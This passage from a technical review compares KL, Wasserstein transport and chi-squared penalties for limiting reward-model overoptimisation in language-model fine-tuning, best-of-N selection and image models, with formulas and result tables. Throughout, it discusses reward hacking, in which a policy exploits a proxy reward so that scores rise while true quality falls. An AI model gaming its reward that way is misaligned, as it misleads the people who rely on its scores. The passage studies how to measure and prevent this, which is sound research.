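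The same study also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without it, but their gold score was no better. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

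A transport penalty could likewise produce a better final model just by stopping the policy at a better point. To rule this out, an experiment has to compare whole curves, and the result can depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same proxy score. They suggest using the proxy score instead. The objection to KL is stronger for transport penalties, which deliberately allow some changes with a large KL divergence.

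### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model can measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. An answer that only looks correct may get a high score from both models, and the exploit then looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models' errors may be correlated, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

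Later work has used this design with other judges and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the gold score for methods that train without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

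Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

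$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ comes from the same inequality that Mroueh used. The other part holds because the comparisons give no information about answers that never appeared in them, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the at most $2M$ answers that did. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful budget from 9.9 to 13.3 nats, but raises the largest possible gain by only 16%. The square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. None of the studies of transport penalties offers a similar rule for choosing $\beta$ from the amount of preference data.

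### Best-of-N selection with a transport penalty

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, apply a transport penalty when choosing among finished answers, without training the language model. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and the method, MBR-BoN, returns the answer $y$ with the highest value of

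$$r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(y,y_i),\qquad d(y,y_i)=1-\cos\big(\text{embedding of }y,\ \text{embedding of }y_i\big).$$

The sum divided by $N$ equals $W_1$ between a policy that always returns $y$ and the $N$ sampled answers, because a deterministic policy allows only one coupling. For example, suppose an unusual answer has a reward of 1.0 and an average distance of 0.6 from the samples, and a typical answer has a reward of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.3. The method returns the typical answer once $\beta$ exceeds 0.67. With a very large $\beta$, the reward has no practical effect and the method returns the most central answer, as in the older method of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

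Computing the distances for 128 answers took 2 seconds, compared with 134 seconds to generate them.

This is a mild test of a transport penalty, because every candidate is a sample from the reference model. The policy can't move to an answer that the reference would almost never write, so losing the support constraint does little harm. Best-of-128 selection stays within 3.9 nats of the reference even without a penalty.

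Jinnai and colleagues used three public reward models (SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST) as proxies and a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the gold model. They took prompts from AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. MBR-BoN had lower proxy scores than plain best-of-$N$ and, in most settings, higher gold scores. It had little or no advantage when the proxy agreed closely with the gold model.

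Another experiment is closer to Gao and colleagues' design. The proxies were small models trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, and the gold model was a larger one trained on all 9,600. Plain best-of-$N$ improved at first and then got worse as $N$ grew. MBR-BoN's lead over plain best-of-$N$ was largest with many samples and a poorly aligned proxy, as one would expect if the penalty reduces overoptimisation. With 4,000 comparisons, the two methods did about equally well.

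Models trained with DPO on answers chosen by MBR-BoN got higher average gold scores over three runs than models trained on answers chosen by plain best-of-$N$. GPT-4o also rated the MBR-BoN-trained models higher.

### When transport beats the KL version

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared the penalties on three datasets with five proxies, again using Eurus-RM-7B as the gold model and 128 answers per prompt. The table shows six of the fifteen settings, ordered by the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores. The other figures are the percentage of prompts on which each method's answer had a higher gold score than plain best-of-$N$'s, counting ties as half.

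| Dataset and proxy | Correlation | Random answer | MBR (no reward) | Transport | KL | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 46.9 | 54.8 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 40.4 | 54.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 | 50.3 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 49.9 |
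| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 44.9 | 52.7 |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

In the first row, a random answer from the reference model beat the answer with the highest proxy reward slightly more often than not. Selecting on the proxy therefore made the output slightly worse, and the transport penalty reversed this. Much of the improvement came from choosing typical answers, since MBR decoding scored 57.4% without using the reward. The penalty made no difference where the proxy was good. The standard error of these win rates is at most 1.8 points, so transport's lead over plain best-of-$N$ is hard to distinguish from noise outside the two harmlessness rows.

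Transport beat the KL penalty in 13 of the 15 settings, but the comparison is unfair to KL. For a policy that always returns $y$, the KL divergence from the reference is $-\log\pi_0(y)$, which can run into the thousands for a long answer. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1,039 in this quantity across 128 answers. Even at $\beta=0.0001$, the smallest value that Ichihara and colleagues tried, a difference of that size changes the penalty by about 0.1, which can outweigh a small difference in reward. Tuning selected this value in all 15 settings. With $\beta=0$ the method is plain best-of-$N$ and scores 50% by definition, so trying smaller values of $\beta$ would have removed most of KL's losses. Jinnai and colleagues found that the KL version improved on plain best-of-$N$ only marginally.

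The KL penalty does poorly here partly because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the penalty favours short answers. The last column of the table gives results for a penalty of $\beta$ divided by the number of tokens, which favours longer answers instead. This simple rule beat the transport penalty in 9 of the 15 settings. It may have done so by correcting a real bias toward short answers, or because the gold model, Eurus-RM-7B, overrates long ones. Testing with another gold model would not show which explanation is right if that model had the same bias.

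Both studies chose $\beta$ by gold score on a separate set of prompts, so a developer would also need some true labels, though perhaps not many. Jinnai and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat plain best-of-$N$. The ground metric still has blind spots, such as negation.

Other penalties have a stronger guarantee for this kind of selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule that acts like best-of-$N$ when $N$ is small and provably does not get worse as $N$ grows. According to the paper, the only earlier rule with such a guarantee uses a chi-squared penalty.

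### Image models

Image generators offer a case where researchers have trained with a transport penalty and measured qualities other than the training reward. A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image by following a learned velocity field $v$. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, penalise the average squared difference between the trained model's velocities and the reference model's:

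$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-v_{0}(x_t,t)\big\|^2.$$

As with flow policies in offline reinforcement learning, this penalty bounds $W_2^2$ up to the factor $e^{2L}$, and computing it requires no transport solver.

ORW-CFM-W2 uses a fixed penalty weight. Its successor, ADRPO, uses a weight of $1-A$ for each image, where $A$ is the image's advantage, clipped to between $-1$ and 1. The penalty therefore disappears for the highest-scoring images and doubles for the lowest-scoring ones. This makes sense if high scores are deserved, but an image that exploits the proxy also gets a high score, so the method would remove the penalty where it is needed.

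The training reward was the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The two transport methods did not use the metrics in the other columns during training.

| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PicScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (Stable Diffusion 3) | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| Fixed $W_2$ penalty | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
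| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

With the fixed $W_2$ penalty, the CLIP score rose while diversity and the aesthetic score fell below the reference model's. This looks like mild exploitation, although two human-preference scores (ImageReward and PicScore) improved. ADRPO improved on every measure, but its penalty may not be the reason. It also changed the reward term to push the model away from low-scoring images, whereas the fixed-penalty method could only give them less weight. DPO learned from a fixed dataset rather than the CLIP score, so its results don't isolate the penalty's effect either. The table has no KL-penalised version of the same training, and all its scores come from automatic models that may share errors.

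For text, Fan and colleagues keep the adaptive weight but apply it to a KL penalty, because a language model has no velocity field to compare. Their language-model results are therefore not evidence about transport penalties.

### Robust regret as a contrast

The Wasserstein method with the clearest gold-reward result does not penalise the distance between policies. Wang and colleagues' policy, described at the start, minimises its worst-case regret over rewards close to the proxy. For a list of proxy scores $r$, the problem is

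$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\|s-r\|_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_i\pi_i s_i\Big].$$

The bracket is the regret under the rewards $s$. Standard robust optimisation drops the term $\max_i s_i$ and maximises the worst-case reward itself.

Suppose two answers have proxy rewards of 1 and 0.6, and $\delta=1$. If the policy always gives the first answer, the worst case raises the second answer's reward to 1.6, for a regret of 0.6. If it gives the first answer 70% of the time, the worst-case regret falls to 0.42, the minimum. Standard robust optimisation would choose each answer half the time, because favouring either one exposes the policy to a larger loss. It therefore ignores the proxy's ranking here, which the regret objective still uses.

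In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27, PPO reached 1.20, and standard robust optimisation reached 0.79. The regret method adds a bonus to GRPO's reward, so its 0.16 lead over GRPO is the most relevant difference. A peak is the best point of a run, and a developer without gold scores would not know when to stop there. The peak also doesn't measure how far the gold reward falls afterwards.

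### Chi-squared penalties on misspecified rewards

The strongest alternative to a transport penalty is probably the chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues apply to occupancy measures. They report that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions, both in simulated control tasks and in RLHF. A 2026 follow-up to their work, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trains the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy.

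The bound behind the newer method takes only a few steps. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let $g$ be the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ the divergence between the two occupancy measures. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average remainder is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The $g^2$ is subtracted because that part of the policy's change only raised the proxy. Therefore

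$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

On the same scale, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise $g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Both expressions are positive for exactly the same policies, those with $g^2>(1-\rho^2)\chi^2$. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\chi^2=4$, the proxy gain has to exceed 1.73 standard deviations. The two methods guarantee an improvement for the same policies but can rank those policies differently. Relative to the proxy term, the newer method's penalty weight is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$. At $\rho=0.3$ this weight is 3.2, compared with 0.95 for the older method, and at $\rho=0.9$ the two weights are nearly equal.

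People can estimate $\rho$ by grading samples of the reference policy's behaviour, but those samples are not enough to check a Lipschitz constant. Like KL, the chi-squared penalty keeps the policy within the reference's support.

In five environments modelled on real problems, the newer method had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This was likely, because the newer method trains directly on the worst case. Its average reward was also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, and this result is more informative.

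### Which tests exist

The table below includes the language-model and offline studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Transport distance between policies | Measure of true reward | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | No (KL) | Gold model | Equal KL and equal proxy reward |
| Jinnai and colleagues | Yes, from one chosen answer to the samples | Gold model | Equal number of samples |
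| Ichihara and colleagues | Yes, same penalty | Gold model | 128 samples, tuned $\beta$ |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, an upper bound on $W_2$ for images | Other automatic scores | Trained models |
| Na and colleagues | Yes, between next-token distributions | GPT-4o's preferences | Trained models, best $\beta$ |
| Wu and colleagues; Omura and colleagues | Yes, between action distributions | Simulator return, with a learned value as the proxy | Tuned settings |
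| Wang and colleagues | No (between reward distributions) | Gold model | Peak gold reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No (chi-squared) | The task's true reward | The reference policy's true reward |
| *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* | No (chi-squared) | Rewards at several correlations with the proxy | Worst-case and average reward |

No study in the table compares a transport penalty with a KL penalty at equal proxy reward, or trains a language model under a transport penalty while tracking both proxy and gold rewards throughout training. The studies also don't test transport penalties on the misspecified control tasks where chi-squared penalties have worked.

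The first gap would be the easiest to fill, at least for best-of-$N$ selection. Jinnai and colleagues already plot MBR-BoN's proxy and gold scores for many values of $\beta$ and $N$, and their code is public. The remaining work would be to run the KL version over a grid that includes much smaller values of $\beta$, then compare the two penalties' gold scores at matching proxy scores.
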